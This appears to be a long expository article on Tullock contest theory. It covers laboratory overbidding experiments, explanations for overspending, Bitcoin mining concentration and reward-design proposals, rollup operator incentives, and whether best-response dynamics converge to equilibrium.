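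Dickson and colleagues proved in 2016 that a contest for a divided prize has exactly one equilibrium under broad assumptions about preferences, even if participants differ. For a given total of contributions, a participant with a larger share values another unit of prize money less, and contributing more lowers the return on more of its existing contributions. Both effects reduce its gain from contributing, so only one share is consistent with each total and the share-function proof works. Unlike Yamazaki's theorem for raffles, this result needs no condition on how risk aversion changes with wealth.

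A larger prize can also reduce contributions, as it did for Long and Vousden's lobbyists. In an example by Dickson and colleagues, participants value only the part of their allocation above some minimum. Suppose three participants, each with a unit cost of 1, need at least 10 and value anything above that at its square root. Each contributes 2.8 when the prize is 36, 2.1 when it is 60, and 2.4 when it is 120. At 36, an equal share leaves only 2 above the minimum, so a little more is worth a lot to each participant, and contributions are high. Dickson and colleagues use this reasoning in their 2018 paper to explain why lobbying and protest may intensify when governments cut spending.

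### The first experiments

Laboratory subjects spend more than almost all of these predictions. In the earliest test, *An experimental investigation of efficient rent-seeking*, Millner and Pratt (1989) found that subjects spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount when the exponent was 1.

Millner and Pratt's subjects could add to their spending throughout a round while watching what the others bought, whereas players in Tullock's game choose once, simultaneously. Millner and Pratt also compared their results for an exponent of 3 with a pure equilibrium that doesn't exist. Shogren and Baik (1991), in *Reexamining Efficient Rent-Seeking in Laboratory Markets*, gave subjects a table of the average payoff from every combination of choices, and with an exponent of 1 the subjects' behaviour matched the equilibrium.

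Potters, de Vries and van Winden (1998), in *An experimental examination of rational rent-seeking*, objected that only ten pairs took part in that experiment and that each subject met the same opponent repeatedly, which makes it easier to cooperate by spending little. In their own experiment, 66 students played 30 rounds with a new opponent each time. The students had a payoff table and bid whole points, up to 15, for a prize of 13. The equilibrium bid was 3.

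The most common bid was indeed 3, but the average was 5.05, or 68 per cent too high. In the last ten rounds the average was still 4.50. Even subjects who expected aggressive opponents had no reason to bid so much, because the payoff table showed that a bid above 3 is never the most profitable, whatever the opponent does.

Later experiments mostly found overspending of this size. In the sample reviewed by Sheremeta (2013), the median excess over the equilibrium is 72 per cent. *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024) revisits pooled data from 30 contests. In these data, the excess grows with the number of contestants, and it first rises and then falls as subjects' budgets grow.

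### Dividing the prize in the laboratory

Most of these experiments raffled the prize and charged one unit of money for each ticket. Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy (2014), in *Overbidding and overspreading in rent-seeking experiments*, varied both features. They ran 12 sessions of 12 students, with 36 students in each of four designs. In each of 30 rounds, the computer put the students into new groups of four, and each group bid for a prize of 80 francs, the experiment's currency. A bid of $e$ cost either $e$ or $e^2/30$ francs, and the computer either divided the prize or drew a winner. They chose the quadratic cost so that the equilibrium bid was 15 in all four designs.

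| Prize and cost | Average bid | Median bid | Predicted spending, share of prize | Actual spending, share of prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raffled, linear | 26.2 | 20.0 | 75% | 131% |
| Divided, linear | 23.0 | 17.5 | 75% | 115% |
| Raffled, convex | 29.0 | 26.0 | 38% | 197% |
| Divided, convex | 17.7 | 16.3 | 38% | 65% |

Dividing the prize brought bids closer to the equilibrium and made them less varied. It lowered the average bid by more than 11 francs under convex costs, a highly significant drop, but the drop under linear costs was not statistically significant. Bids fell somewhat over the first 15 rounds and then barely changed. The average student would have earned more by bidding nothing, except when the prize was divided and costs were convex.

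Convex costs make it more expensive to bid too much. Against three rivals who each bid 15, raising one's own bid from 15 to 26 loses 1.7 francs under linear costs and 5.7 under convex ones. That fits the results for the divided prize. But when the prize was raffled, convex costs didn't lower the average bid. They made very high bids too expensive and small ones cheap, so students who might otherwise have sat out joined in. Under linear costs, 8 of the 36 students in the raffle mostly stayed out in the second half, with median bids below 1. Under convex costs, most bids were between 20 and 30.

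Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton (2013), in *Information feedback and contest structure in rent-seeking games*, found that the effect of dividing the prize depends on what subjects learn after each round. They had 123 students play 60 rounds in fixed groups of three for a prize of 1,000 points. Each could spend up to 1,000, and the equilibrium was 222. Some students saw only their own earnings, and others also saw what their rivals had spent and earned. In the last 30 rounds, average spending exceeded the equilibrium by these amounts:

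| | Saw own earnings only | Saw rivals' spending and earnings too |
|---|---|---|
| Divided | About 0% | 20% |
| Raffled | 67% | 13% |

Dividing the prize eliminated overspending on average when students saw only their own earnings. When they saw everything, the two rules gave statistically indistinguishable results. Students can learn much more from their own earnings when the prize is divided. A student who spends 200 points and receives 250 can work out that the total spent was 800 and that the rivals spent 600. In a raffle, students learn only whether they won. Raffle groups whose members saw only their own earnings spent more than the prize was worth in 59 per cent of rounds.

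In another raffle, students could choose whether rivals would see each ticket they bought. By the second half, 88 per cent of their spending was hidden, and total spending was 79 per cent above the equilibrium. Contestants given this choice may therefore hide their spending from one another and bear the cost.

Fallucchi and colleagues review other comparisons, whose results are less consistent. In a one-shot experiment, Schmidt and co-authors found no significant difference between dividing the prize and raffling it, and spending was below the equilibrium under both rules, which is unusual. Sheremeta and co-authors ran 20 rounds and found excess spending under both rules, but significantly less when they divided the prize. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that two of the older experiments with little or no overspending divided the prize.

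### Unequal participants in the laboratory

Few experiments use unequal participants, and their results fit the theory less well than one might expect. In theory, two participants who differ in ability spend the same amount as each other, and both spend less as the gap widens. *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests* gives the intuition that the stronger participant can keep the same chance of winning with less effort, while the weaker one's effort improves its chance by less.

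*An experimental investigation of asymmetric contests* (Fonseca, 2009) tested two-player contests with unequal abilities. Overbidding was heavy in every version, but average behaviour changed in the direction the theory predicts. The averages describe few individuals, though, because subjects tended to bid either very high or very low.

In *Inequality and Competitive Effort*, Fallucchi, Ramalingam and colleagues compared unequal budgets, abilities and possible outcomes, again with two players. Total effort was highest when abilities were unequal, because the disadvantaged players reacted very aggressively instead of giving up. *Heterogeneity in Rent-Seeking Contests with Multiple Stages* (2013) studied contests with successive elimination rounds and found that cost differences raised spending where the theory predicted a fall.

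Two-player experiments can't test whether weak players stay out, because both players are always active under plain proportional sharing. Anderson and Stafford (2003), in *An Experimental Analysis of Rent Seeking under Varying Competitive Conditions*, varied the number of competitors, their costs and whether there was an entry fee. As predicted, unequal costs and the fee each reduced participation, and the fee also reduced spending. But far fewer people took part than the theory predicted, and unequal costs did not generally reduce spending.

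Low participation may be a sensible response to overspending by others. The cut-off cost is the prize divided by the total, so if the snow firms cleared 72 per cent more than the predicted 30 tonnes, the cut-off would fall from 3 a tonne to 1.74. That is below Firm 2's cost of 2, so Firm 2 should stay out, although in equilibrium it would enter and get a third of the fund. This doesn't explain why the people who remain overspend.

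### Why people overspend

Risk aversion can't explain it. Chowdhury and colleagues report that in most experiments, risk-averse subjects spend significantly less than others.

Subjects may enjoy winning for its own sake. Fonseca conjectured this in an earlier version of the experiment, *It's not how you play the game, it's winning that matters*, and Fallucchi and colleagues report that Sheremeta later developed a way to measure this enjoyment and found support for the conjecture. If winning is worth an extra $w$, the participant acts as if the prize were $R + w$. But $w$ would have to be implausibly large to explain the results. In the raffle with linear costs, winning would have to be worth about 60 francs on top of the prize of 80 to raise the average bid from 15 to the observed 26.2. The raffle with convex costs would require about 220. When the prize was divided and nobody won outright,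 the average bid under linear costs was still 23.

Spite, or a wish to earn more than others, would work under both rules. Suppose a participant cares only about the difference between its own earnings and the average of its $n-1$ rivals'. Each unit of prize money it gains is also a unit its rivals lose, so it acts as if the prize were $n/(n-1)$ times as large. Total spending is then

$$\frac{n-1}{n} \cdot \frac{n}{n-1}\,R = R,$$

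the whole prize. Herrmann and Orzen, whose results Fallucchi and colleagues describe, found that their subjects did behave as if they gained something extra from earning more than an opponent. Still, pure rivalry of this kind stops at 100 per cent of the prize, and the four-player groups with linear costs spent 115 and 131 per cent.

Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2020), in *Rent dissipation in share contests*, suggest that people may place a high value on each extra unit of prize money when the amount is small. In their model, $n$ equal participants with linear costs spend more than a divided prize is worth if $v'(R/n)$ exceeds $n/(n-1)$. For a group of four, another franc of prize money would have to be worth more than 1.33 francs of cost. This is plausible for lobbyists who spend time and receive public funds. It is less plausible in a laboratory, where students pay and receive the same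 francs and have little reason to value a franc won more than a franc saved. If they care only about their net earnings, their valuation of the prize does not affect how much they spend.

Misjudged probabilities could affect bids only when the prize is awarded by lottery, where people may overestimate a small chance of winning and so overvalue their tickets. That would fit the lower bids when the prize is shared, but Chowdhury and colleagues note that distorted perceptions of probability do not explain the overall pattern.

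Mistakes explain more of the evidence. A subject who bids at random bids half of the maximum on average, which is 40 in the four-player experiment with an equilibrium of 15. Random bidding therefore raises the average in most of these experiments. In the experiment by Potters and colleagues, random bids would average 7.5, far above the lottery equilibrium of 3. In a second version, where the highest bidder always won, the predicted average was 6 and subjects bid 5.96. Mistakes also fit the decline in bids over early rounds and the sensitivity to feedback, since a liking for winning should not depend on whether subjects can see what their rivals spent.

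Chowdhury and colleagues tested this account with a standard model in which people make errors, but make costlier ones less often. They scored its fit from 0, no better than random bidding, to 1, a perfect match. With a divided prize, the model scored 0.71 under linear costs and 0.96 under convex costs. With a raffle, it scored 0.46 and 0.53. Even under convex costs, where the model fits the raffle slightly better, it predicts that the most common bid is below 15, but most students bid between 20 and 30.

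## Bitcoin mining rewards and concentration, 2018 to 2026

Bitcoin mining is a real-world Tullock contest with a new winner about every ten minutes. Bitcoin is a digital currency that no bank or company controls. Its transactions go into a public ledger one block at a time, and miners compete to add the next block by solving a puzzle for which random guessing is the only known method. Every guess has the same tiny chance of success, so a miner that makes 2 per cent of all guesses wins 2 per cent of blocks on average. A miner's expected share of the rewards therefore equals its share of total computing power.

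Each block brings its winner a fixed 3.125 bitcoin. Adding machines doesn't add blocks, because Bitcoin's software regularly resets the puzzle's difficulty to keep blocks ten minutes apart. The difficulty can also fall, as NewsBTC's *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Falls 9.13%, Giving Active Miners Some Breathing Room* (2026) reports it did on 14 November. Users also pay small fees. EconoTimes' *Independent Bitcoin Miners Find 41 Blocks So Far in 2026* (2026) reports that independent miners earned about 129 bitcoin from the 41 blocks they found in 2026 up to 28 November, so fees added only about 1 per cent to the fixed reward.

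Miners pay for machines and electricity whether or not they win, and electricity prices vary widely by location. If $x_i$ is miner $i$'s computing power and $c_i$ is its cost per unit, the payoff has the same form as in the snow fund.

### Why the reward is proportional

*An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) compares rules for dividing block rewards among miners by four conditions: miners with equal computing power should get equal rewards, the rule should pay out the whole reward, no miner should gain by posing as several, and no group should gain by posing as one. Only the proportional rule, which Bitcoin uses, meets all four.

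If rewards were proportional to the square of computing power, miners could gain by merging. For example, if three miners had 1, 1 and 2 units, the two small miners would each get a sixth of the rewards. If they merged, they would get half between them instead of a third. With a square root, or any other exponent below one, miners would gain by splitting up instead.

If the rule can pay out less than the full reward, the other conditions still allow it to divide a smaller prize proportionally. The size of that prize can depend on total computing power.

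Leshno and Strack (2020), in *Bitcoin: An Axiomatic Approach and an Impossibility Theorem*, reach a similar result. They show that any system that satisfies anonymity and gives miners no incentive to merge or create fake identities must have Bitcoin's reward scheme. They also derive an impossibility result for risk-averse miners. In Bitcoin, for example, the 41 blocks found by independent miners were fewer than one in a thousand of all blocks in that period, so a small miner working alone may wait years for a reward. Joining with others gives it the same average income with far less risk, which a risk-averse miner wants even though the formula itself offers no gain from merging.

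These conditions take each miner's computing power as given. They leave open how much each one will buy.

### Small cost differences, large shares

Arnosti and Weinberg (2018), in *Bitcoin: A Natural Oligopoly*, answer that question with Tullock's model and unequal costs. Their equilibrium is the one already derived for the snow firms, in which an active miner $j$ has a share of $1 - c_j/k^*$, where $k^*$ is the cut-off cost. If another miner $i$ is also active, its cost must be below $k^*$. Replacing $k^*$ by the smaller number $c_i$ gives

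$$\sigma_j \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{c_j}{c_i}.$$

A miner whose costs are 20 per cent lower than any other active miner's therefore holds at least 20 per cent of all computing power. The actual share can be well above this bound. Firm 1's costs are half of Firm 2's, which guarantees it at least half of the snow fund, but it gets two-thirds.

By the same reasoning, whether a miner takes part depends on how much lower each lower-cost rival's costs are, as a percentage of the miner's own. The miner takes part only if these percentages add up to less than 100. For example, a miner stays out if three rivals have costs 20 per cent lower and five have costs 10 per cent lower, because the percentages add up to 110.

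In one of Arnosti and Weinberg's examples, miner $i$ has a cost of $i/(i+1)$, so the costs are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, all less than twice the lowest. Only seven miners take part, however many there are, because the cut-off is about 0.88 and the eighth miner's cost is 0.89, less than 2 per cent above the seventh's. The first miner has 43 per cent of the computing power, the second 24 per cent and the seventh 0.6 per cent.

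In another example, the miners' costs are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, each halving the distance to 1. Every miner takes part, but the first has at least half of the computing power and the first two together have at least three-quarters. With ten miners, the tenth has about 0.1 per cent. One miner can therefore hold a majority even when many are active.

Economies of scale make concentration worse, even among miners with equal costs. Arnosti and Weinberg represent them with an exponent above one ($\alpha$ in their notation, $r$ here). As in any contest with increasing returns, each active miner then needs a share of at least $1 - 1/r$. Very small economies are enough to matter:

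| Exponent $r$ | Cost of a second unit of power, relative to the first | Minimum share | Most miners that can be active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/99 | 98.6% | 1% | 100 |
| 1.05 | 93.5% | 4.8% | 21 |
| 1.1 | 87.8% | 9.1% | 11 |

When costs also differ, the two effects combine. If miners $i$ and $j$ are both active, $j$'s share is at least $1 - c_j/(r\,c_i)$, so with an exponent of 1.1, a 20 per cent cost advantage guarantees the cheaper miner at least 27 per cent of the computing power. This bound requires both miners to be active, because incumbents can keep out a cheaper rival. With an exponent of 10/9, ten equal miners can shut out a newcomer whose costs are 9 per cent lower.

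Large miners get bulk discounts on machines and cheaper electricity and cooling. Bitcoin's rules may add to their advantage. When two miners solve the puzzle at almost the same time, only one of their blocks survives. The miner who finds the next block decides which, and a large miner is more likely to find it. A large miner may also profit from delaying the announcement of a block. The axioms don't prevent any of this, since they concern the reward formula and assume that miners follow the rules.

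Arnosti and Weinberg conclude that concentration will persist as long as these incentives do. They suggest considering systems that select miners by their holdings of the currency, because the cost of holding money varies less between people than the price of electricity does.

### Limited capacity and new machines

The model assumes that the lowest-cost miner can expand without its cost per unit rising. Capponi, Ólafsson and Alsabah (2021), in *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies*, object that miners buy cheap electricity under wholesale contracts that cap the supply. They add a term $\gamma x_i^2/2$ to each miner's cost, which makes each additional unit of computing power cost more than the last. The first unit still costs $c_i$, so a miner is active whenever $c_i$ is below the reward per unit of computing power, $R/Y$. However, $R/Y$ now depends on the size of the prize.

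Take three miners with the snow firms' costs of 1, 2 and 4, and let $\gamma$ be 0.1:

| Prize | Total computing power | Reward per unit | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, without capacity limits | Prize divided by 3 | 3 | 67%, 33%, 0% |
| 45 | 11.1 | 4.1 | 59%, 40%, 1% |
| 90 | 20 | 4.5 | 54%, 38%, 8% |
| 180 | 34.5 | 5.2 | 49%, 37%, 14% |

Without capacity limits, doubling the prize doubles each active miner's computing power, and the third miner stays out however large the prize is. With capacity limits, the lower-cost miners can't expand as fast as the prize grows, so the third miner can enter profitably. It drops out if the prize falls to 40.

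Some evidence fits this version better than the plain model, in which a smaller prize drives nobody out. When Bitcoin's block reward halved in 2020, as it does about every four years, many small, inefficient mining farms closed. Capponi and colleagues also find that Bitcoin's total computing power has grown less than proportionally with the mining reward. Delays in delivering new machines could temporarily produce the same pattern, so this finding doesn't establish that electricity contracts are the cause.

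The second change is an earlier stage in which miners can replace some of their machines with the newest model. Upgrading lowers a miner's running cost but costs money, and a previously inactive miner must also pay a fixed setup fee. In equilibrium, every active miner closes the same fraction of the gap between its own cost and that of the newest hardware. High-cost miners have the widest gap, so their costs fall most. If the newest hardware has a cost of 1 and miners close a quarter of the gap, costs of 1, 2 and 4 become 1, 1.75 and 3.25. With a prize of 90, the largest miner's share then falls from 54 to 49 per cent and the smallest's rises from 8 to 13 per cent.

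This catching-up depends on the assumption that any miner that upgrades completely reaches the same cost as every other. That is hard to accept in full, because new machines don't make a miner's electricity cheaper. In a survey that Capponi and colleagues cite, small miners also said they lacked capital for upgrades. The capacity limit is the more convincing of the two explanations.

In a later version of their paper, Arnosti and Weinberg let miners manufacture machines as well as use them. According to Capponi and colleagues, a single miner then supplies all the others, and the mining shares do not change.

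### A reward that falls as computing power grows

Capacity limits are a fact about miners. Kiffer and Rajaraman (2021), in *HaPPY-Mine*, change the reward instead. It stays at its maximum until total computing power reaches a threshold $Q$, and above the threshold it falls:

$$\text{reward} = R \left(\frac{Q}{Y}\right)^{\delta}.$$

Miners still divide whatever is paid in proportion to their computing power, so the rule belongs to the family that Chen and colleagues identified.

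When the reward falls, an extra unit of computing power earns the going rate multiplied by $1-(1+\delta)\sigma$ instead of $1-\sigma$, because the miner also shrinks the prize it is sharing. This penalty is largest for the largest miner and disappears for a miner with no share yet. The active miners' shares become

$$\sigma_i = \frac{1}{1+\delta}\left(1 - \frac{c_i}{k^*}\right),$$

and they add up to one at a higher cut-off than before. For the costs of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, with $R$, $Q$ and $\delta$ all equal to 1, the result is:

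| | Fixed reward | Falling reward |
|---|---|---|
| Active miners | 7 | 25 |
| Largest miner's share | 43% | 24% |
| Two largest miners' share | 67% | 39% |
| Total computing power | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| Reward paid out | 1 | 0.98 |

The reward falls by only 2 per cent. The prospect of a further fall is what restrains the large miners. Kiffer and Rajaraman prove that, for any set of costs, at least as many miners take part as under a fixed reward. A miner's lead over a higher-cost rival doesn't widen either, apart from cases with several equilibria. (The corollary as printed has this the wrong way round, but its proof is clear.)

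Several equilibria can occur when total computing power is exactly at the threshold. If two miners each have a cost of 0.4, any division between 40–60 and 60–40 is an equilibrium. In von Mouche's version of the contest, the prize shrinks with contributions and has no ceiling, and no equilibrium exists if there are too few participants. The ceiling at $Q$ prevents this, because cutting computing power below the threshold no longer raises the reward.

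Decentralising mining in this way never raises total computing power above its level under a fixed reward. In the example, total computing power is 10 per cent lower, which makes it cheaper for an attacker to acquire a majority. Kiffer and Rajaraman also warn that a steep fall in the reward leaves early miners with a large fraction of the currency. They recommend setting $Q$ at the computing power needed to make an attack too expensive, which requires a forecast of how fast mining hardware will improve.

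### What concentration costs the people who use the ledger

A miner that wins a block also decides which transactions go into it and can charge for the space. Levy, Weinberg and Zhou (2025), in *Analyzing the Economic Impact of Decentralization on Users*, add this second stage to the contest. In their model, miners first win block space in proportion to their computing power, then sell it to users.

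The Tullock structure changes little. In any pure equilibrium, each miner's share of block space is the same as in the ordinary contest, $1 - c_i/k^*$, regardless of user demand. Unlike in the ordinary contest, a miner might hold space back to raise the price. A miner with a small share wouldn't, because it would lose sales while its competitors got most of the benefit of the higher price. The largest miner has the most to gain, so its share is the measure of decentralisation that matters for users.

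In one example, the fraction of users willing to pay a price $p$ is $1-p$, and there is space for three-quarters of all users. A single miner would sell space to only half the users, at a price of 0.5, while three equal miners would sell all the space at 0.25. The equilibrium in which all the space is sold exists only if no miner's share exceeds a third, and three equal miners just meet this condition. If one of them had slightly higher costs than the other two, those two would each have more than a third, and this equilibrium would disappear.

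A pure equilibrium may not exist. If there is space for every user, miners can sell all of it only at a price of zero. In the only other candidate equilibrium, one of the three miners charges 1/6. That miner would earn 1/36 from users but spend 1/27 on computing power, so it would do better not to mine. A block reward can restore an equilibrium, but it does not change the equilibrium price or shares.

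These results apply to patient users, who don't mind which block their transaction goes into. Someone who needs the next block faces a monopolist no matter how many miners there are. Levy and colleagues compare more and less concentrated ledgers, but not with a company that runs a ledger centrally, so their results can't show whether users are better off with Bitcoin than with a bank.

### Useful work and rollup nodes

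Bitcoin's puzzles have no use beyond securing the ledger. In *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work*, Pass (2026) studies blockchains whose miners can use the same operations to earn block rewards and do paid computing, such as running AI models for customers. Pass, who wrote the paper while consulting for Pearl Research Labs, assumes for illustration that a combined operation produces 77 per cent as much of each output as an operation devoted only to that output. Combining the two tasks therefore produces more than splitting the operations evenly between them, which would yield 50 per cent of each output.

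If the currency is valuable enough relative to the market for useful computing, miners use the block reward to undercut ordinary providers. When the block reward is worth half of what customers spend, the price of useful computing falls to 87 per cent of its cost. Pass finds that, at equilibrium prices, a majority attack still costs half the value of the block reward, as it does in Bitcoin, contrary to critics' objection that an attacker could sell the useful output and attack almost for free.

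Pass keeps Tullock's sharing rule but drops the strategic contest. Its miners are so numerous and small that none affects the rate, and free entry raises total spending until it equals the prize. A version with unequal costs replaces the single cost with a supply curve, but each miner is still negligible, so the model can't address concentration.

*One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) studies a contest closer to Tullock's. It concerns optimistic rollups, which process transactions outside a main blockchain and post the results to it. The blockchain accepts a result unless somebody disputes it, usually within a week, so at least one honest party has to redo the computation. A rollup can pay operators to do this. Operators register identities and share a reward in proportion to the number each holds. Running a node costs each operator $c$ once, and each identity costs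 a further $d$. Operators may also enter a second contest, for the role of disputing results, without paying $c$ again.

Here the designer wants many separate operators, each with one identity. With a fixed reward $R$ and $A$ operators, two conditions must hold. Each operator must cover its costs, so $R/A \ge c + d$. None may gain from a second identity, which requires $2R/(A+1) - R/A \le d$. Together they give

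$$A \le 1 + \frac{2d}{c}.$$

Anchuri and colleagues prove that this bound holds for any reward that doesn't fall as identities are added. When identities are cheap, an existing operator can capture more of the reward by adding one than a newcomer can by setting up a node. On Arbitrum One, a large rollup, they estimate that a node costs 1 dollar an hour and an identity costs 0.91 dollars an hour, so the bound allows only two operators. Making each identity do about sixteen times as much work raises the limit to 29.

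A reward that falls as identities are added also gets around the bound, much as in HaPPY-Mine. If each identity earns $63 - 2x$ dollars an hour when there are $x$ identities, thirty operators with one identity each are in equilibrium, and each keeps 1.09 dollars an hour. But fifteen operators with two identities each are also in equilibrium, and each keeps 3.18, so the rule allows the desired outcome but doesn't guarantee it. All operators in this model have the same costs, so it leaves out the cost differences that drive concentration in Arnosti and Weinberg's model.

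### Pools and the current figures

Almost all miners now belong to pools, which combine members' computing power and divide the rewards among them. Each miner therefore receives a share of the prize rather than a chance of winning all of it, so the payoff formula holds without any assumption about attitudes to risk, as Capponi and colleagues note, provided $R$ is the reward after the pool's fees.

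Figures on mining concentration mostly describe pools. In 2018, Arnosti and Weinberg reported that four pools together found more than half of all blocks and six found more than three-quarters. Basis Desk's *Mining Pool Centralization* (November 2026) reported that a few pools, including Foundry USA, AntPool and F2Pool, often coordinate more than half of the computing power. The article is AI-generated and a weak source, but it suggests that little has changed.

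These percentages are the shares of mining pools, whereas the model predicts the share of whoever pays for the machines and electricity and decides how many machines to run. A pool's operator does neither for its members' machines. A pool with 30 per cent of computing power may consist of thousands of owners, none of whom has a cost advantage large enough to produce a 30 per cent share.

Data on owners are scarcer, partly because many conceal their size. A 2017 study that Arnosti and Weinberg cite identified eleven large mining organisations that together controlled more than half of computing power, or about 5 per cent each. In October 2026 the mining company BitFuFu managed about 19.5 exahashes per second (an exahash is a billion billion guesses), according to NewsBTC's *BitFuFu's October Bitcoin Mining Output Falls Despite Steady Hashrate* (2026). NewsBTC's *Bitcoin Hashrate Reclaims One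 Zettahash As Mining Competition Rebounds* (2026) reports that the whole network passed 1,000 exahashes per second that month, so BitFuFu managed just under 2 per cent. It produced only 137 bitcoin, about 1 per cent of the month's new coins, possibly because some of the machines it manages mine for other people.

The plain model predicts much larger owners than these figures show. Its bound implies that if a miner has 5 per cent of computing power, no active miner's costs can be more than about 5 per cent above its own. For a miner with 2 per cent, the limit is about 2 per cent. Electricity is a large part of the cost of mining, and its price varies far more than that. Capacity limits would explain why owners' shares are smaller than predicted, because a miner with very cheap electricity can't buy enough of it to reach the share the model gives it.

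Pools also matter, however, because the operator usually chooses which transactions go into a block. If operators also set the price of block space, users in Levy and colleagues' model are affected by the largest pool's share, even if no owner is large. That share can change without any change in costs. Brooks (2026), in *Binance Pool Exit Sharpens Bitcoin Mining Concentration Concerns*, reported in October that Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, would close its pool in November, which would push its miners towards larger pools. Members can leave a pool far more easily than they can sell their machines, and Capponi and colleagues expect members to leave if a pool grows large enough to threaten the currency they earn.

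## Whether repeated adjustment leads to the equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own contribution, but the definition doesn't include how participants get there. They could calculate the equilibrium in advance if they all knew one another's costs. Otherwise they might start anywhere and keep adjusting to what the others do. Laboratory subjects who did this for dozens of rounds mostly ended up contributing more than the equilibrium amount, but they also made mistakes. It isn't obvious whether participants who made no mistakes would reach the equilibrium.

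The simplest model of adjustment is best-response dynamics. One participant at a time switches to its best response to the others' current contributions, without trying to anticipate their next moves. If there are only two participants, they take turns. With three or more, the order matters, and Ghosh and Goldberg choose each mover at random. As before, a participant whose rivals all contribute nothing contributes a small fixed amount.

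### Equal costs

Suppose two snow firms, each with a cost of 2 a tonne, compete for the fund of 90. In equilibrium each clears 11.25 tonnes. If one firm has cleared a single gram and the two then take turns making their best responses, starting with the other firm, they clear 0.007, 0.54, 4.4, 9.7, 11.19 and 11.25 tonnes. The sixth amount is within 100 grams of the equilibrium.

The climb from a gram is fast because the best response to a tiny rival total $S$ is about $\sqrt{45S}$, far larger than $S$. The last moves are also fast because two equal firms meet at the peaks of their best-response curves, where the curves are flat. If one firm is $d$ tonnes away from the equilibrium, the other's response is about $d^2/45$ tonnes away, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each move. Ghosh and Goldberg prove that the number of moves needed to bring both payoffs within a fraction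 $\varepsilon$ of the best available grows as $\log\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

With three or more equal participants, the best-response curves slope downwards at the equilibrium. If two of three equal firms are each 0.4 tonnes above it, the third goes 0.2 tonnes below it. Each move then removes a fraction of the remaining distance to the equilibrium, so the number of correct digits grows steadily instead of doubling. When every participant is equally likely to move next, Ghosh and Goldberg's bound on the number of moves is proportional to $n\log(n/\varepsilon)$, plus a small allowance for a very low start. Part of this is time spent waiting for every participant to get a turn, which takes about 519 moves on average with 100 participants.

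### A function that every best response maximises

Participants with equal costs can't go round in circles, because each best response raises the same function of everybody's contributions:

$$P = \sum_{i<j} x_i x_j - \frac{kY^3}{3R}.$$

The sum runs over all pairs of participants. If participant $i$ contributes a little more, $P$ changes at the rate

$$S_i - \frac{kY^2}{R} = \frac{Y^2}{R}\left(\frac{R\,S_i}{Y^2} - k\right).$$

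The bracket is the participant's marginal gain minus its cost, which is the rate at which its payoff changes with $x_i$. Since $Y^2/R$ is positive, $P$ and the payoff rise and fall together as $x_i$ varies, and both peak at the best response. Any participant who moves to its best response therefore raises $P$, unless it was already there. $P$ can't rise without limit, because its negative term grows fastest when contributions are large.

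*The lottery contest is a best-response potential game* (Ewerhart, 2017) proves, as its main result, that the lottery contest has a best-response potential, which is a function that each player's best response maximises, given what the others are doing. The result also covers lotteries that may end in a draw, with no winner.

The function $P$ tracks only best responses, so a participant who makes a profitable change that is not a best response may lower it. Suppose two of three equal firms clear 10 tonnes each and the third clears nothing. If the third firm starts clearing 24 tonnes, its profit rises from 0 to about 1.1, but $P$ falls from 41 to −51. Its best response is 10 tonnes, which gives it a profit of 10 and raises $P$ to 100.

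### Unequal costs

The formula for $P$ assumes that all participants have the same cost $k$. With unequal costs, no similar function exists, even if it only has to rise whenever a participant makes a profitable move. Ewerhart (2017), in *Ordinal Potentials in Smooth Games*, proves that such a function requires any two participants to respond to each other in the same direction near the equilibrium. In a contest between two participants with unequal costs, the leader responds to a larger contribution from its rival by contributing more, while the laggard responds by contributing less.

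Firms 1 and 2, with costs of 1 and 2, show what goes wrong. Their equilibrium is 20 and 10 tonnes. Starting from 19 and 11, they can make four moves:

1. Firm 1 goes up to 21 tonnes, and its profit rises from 38 to 38.06.
2. Firm 2 goes down to 9 tonnes, and its profit rises from 8.94 to 9.
3. Firm 1 goes down to 19 tonnes, and its profit rises from 42 to 42.07.
4. Firm 2 goes up to 11 tonnes, and its profit rises from 10.93 to 11.

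Each move is profitable for the firm that makes it, but together the moves return the firms to where they began. No function of the firms' choices can therefore rise at every step, because it would have to end higher than it started at the same set of choices.

These are small profitable moves, not best responses, and Firms 1 and 2 do reach the equilibrium if they best-respond in turn. Whether two participants get there depends on how strongly they react to each other. The slope of participant $i$'s best response is $\tfrac12\sqrt{R/(k_iS)} - 1$. In equilibrium, $S$ is the other participant's contribution $x_j$, and the first-order condition gives $R/k_i = Y^2/x_j$. The slope is therefore

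$$\frac12\sqrt{\frac{Y^2}{x_j^2}} - 1 = \frac{1}{2\sigma_j} - 1 .$$

Firm 1's rival has a third of the total, so the slope of Firm 1's best response is $1/2$. Firm 2's slope is $-1/4$. If Firm 2 clears one tonne more than its equilibrium amount, Firm 1 adds half a tonne, and Firm 2 then clears an eighth of a tonne less than its equilibrium amount. Each round, in which both firms move once, shrinks a small gap to an eighth of its size and reverses its sign.

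In general, a round multiplies a small gap by the product of the two slopes. If $\rho$ is the higher cost divided by the lower one, the shares are $\rho/(1+\rho)$ and $1/(1+\rho)$, and the product is

$$-\frac{(\rho-1)^2}{4\rho}.$$

| Cost ratio $\rho$ | Gap after one round, as a multiple of the gap before |
|---|---|
| 2 | −0.13 |
| 4 | −0.56 |
| 5 | −0.80 |
| 6 | −1.04 |
| 10 | −2.03 |

Gaps shrink only if $(\rho-1)^2 < 4\rho$, or $\rho^2 - 6\rho + 1 < 0$, which means

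$$\rho < 3 + 2\sqrt2 \approx 5.83 .$$

Above this ratio the equilibrium still exists and is still the only one, but participants who start close to it move away.

Suppose Firm 1, with a cost of 1, faces a rival with a cost of 6. In equilibrium they clear about 11.0 and 1.8 tonnes. If Firm 1 begins at 11.5, the rival responds with 1.63, Firm 1 drops to 10.49, the rival rises to 2.05, and Firm 1 goes back up to 11.54, slightly farther from equilibrium than where it began. After a few dozen turns each, they settle into a cycle in which Firm 1 clears 14.6 tonnes, the rival 0.19, Firm 1 3.9, and the rival 3.7, before Firm 1 returns to 14.6. Neither firm ever stops working, and each move is the best response to the other firm's last.

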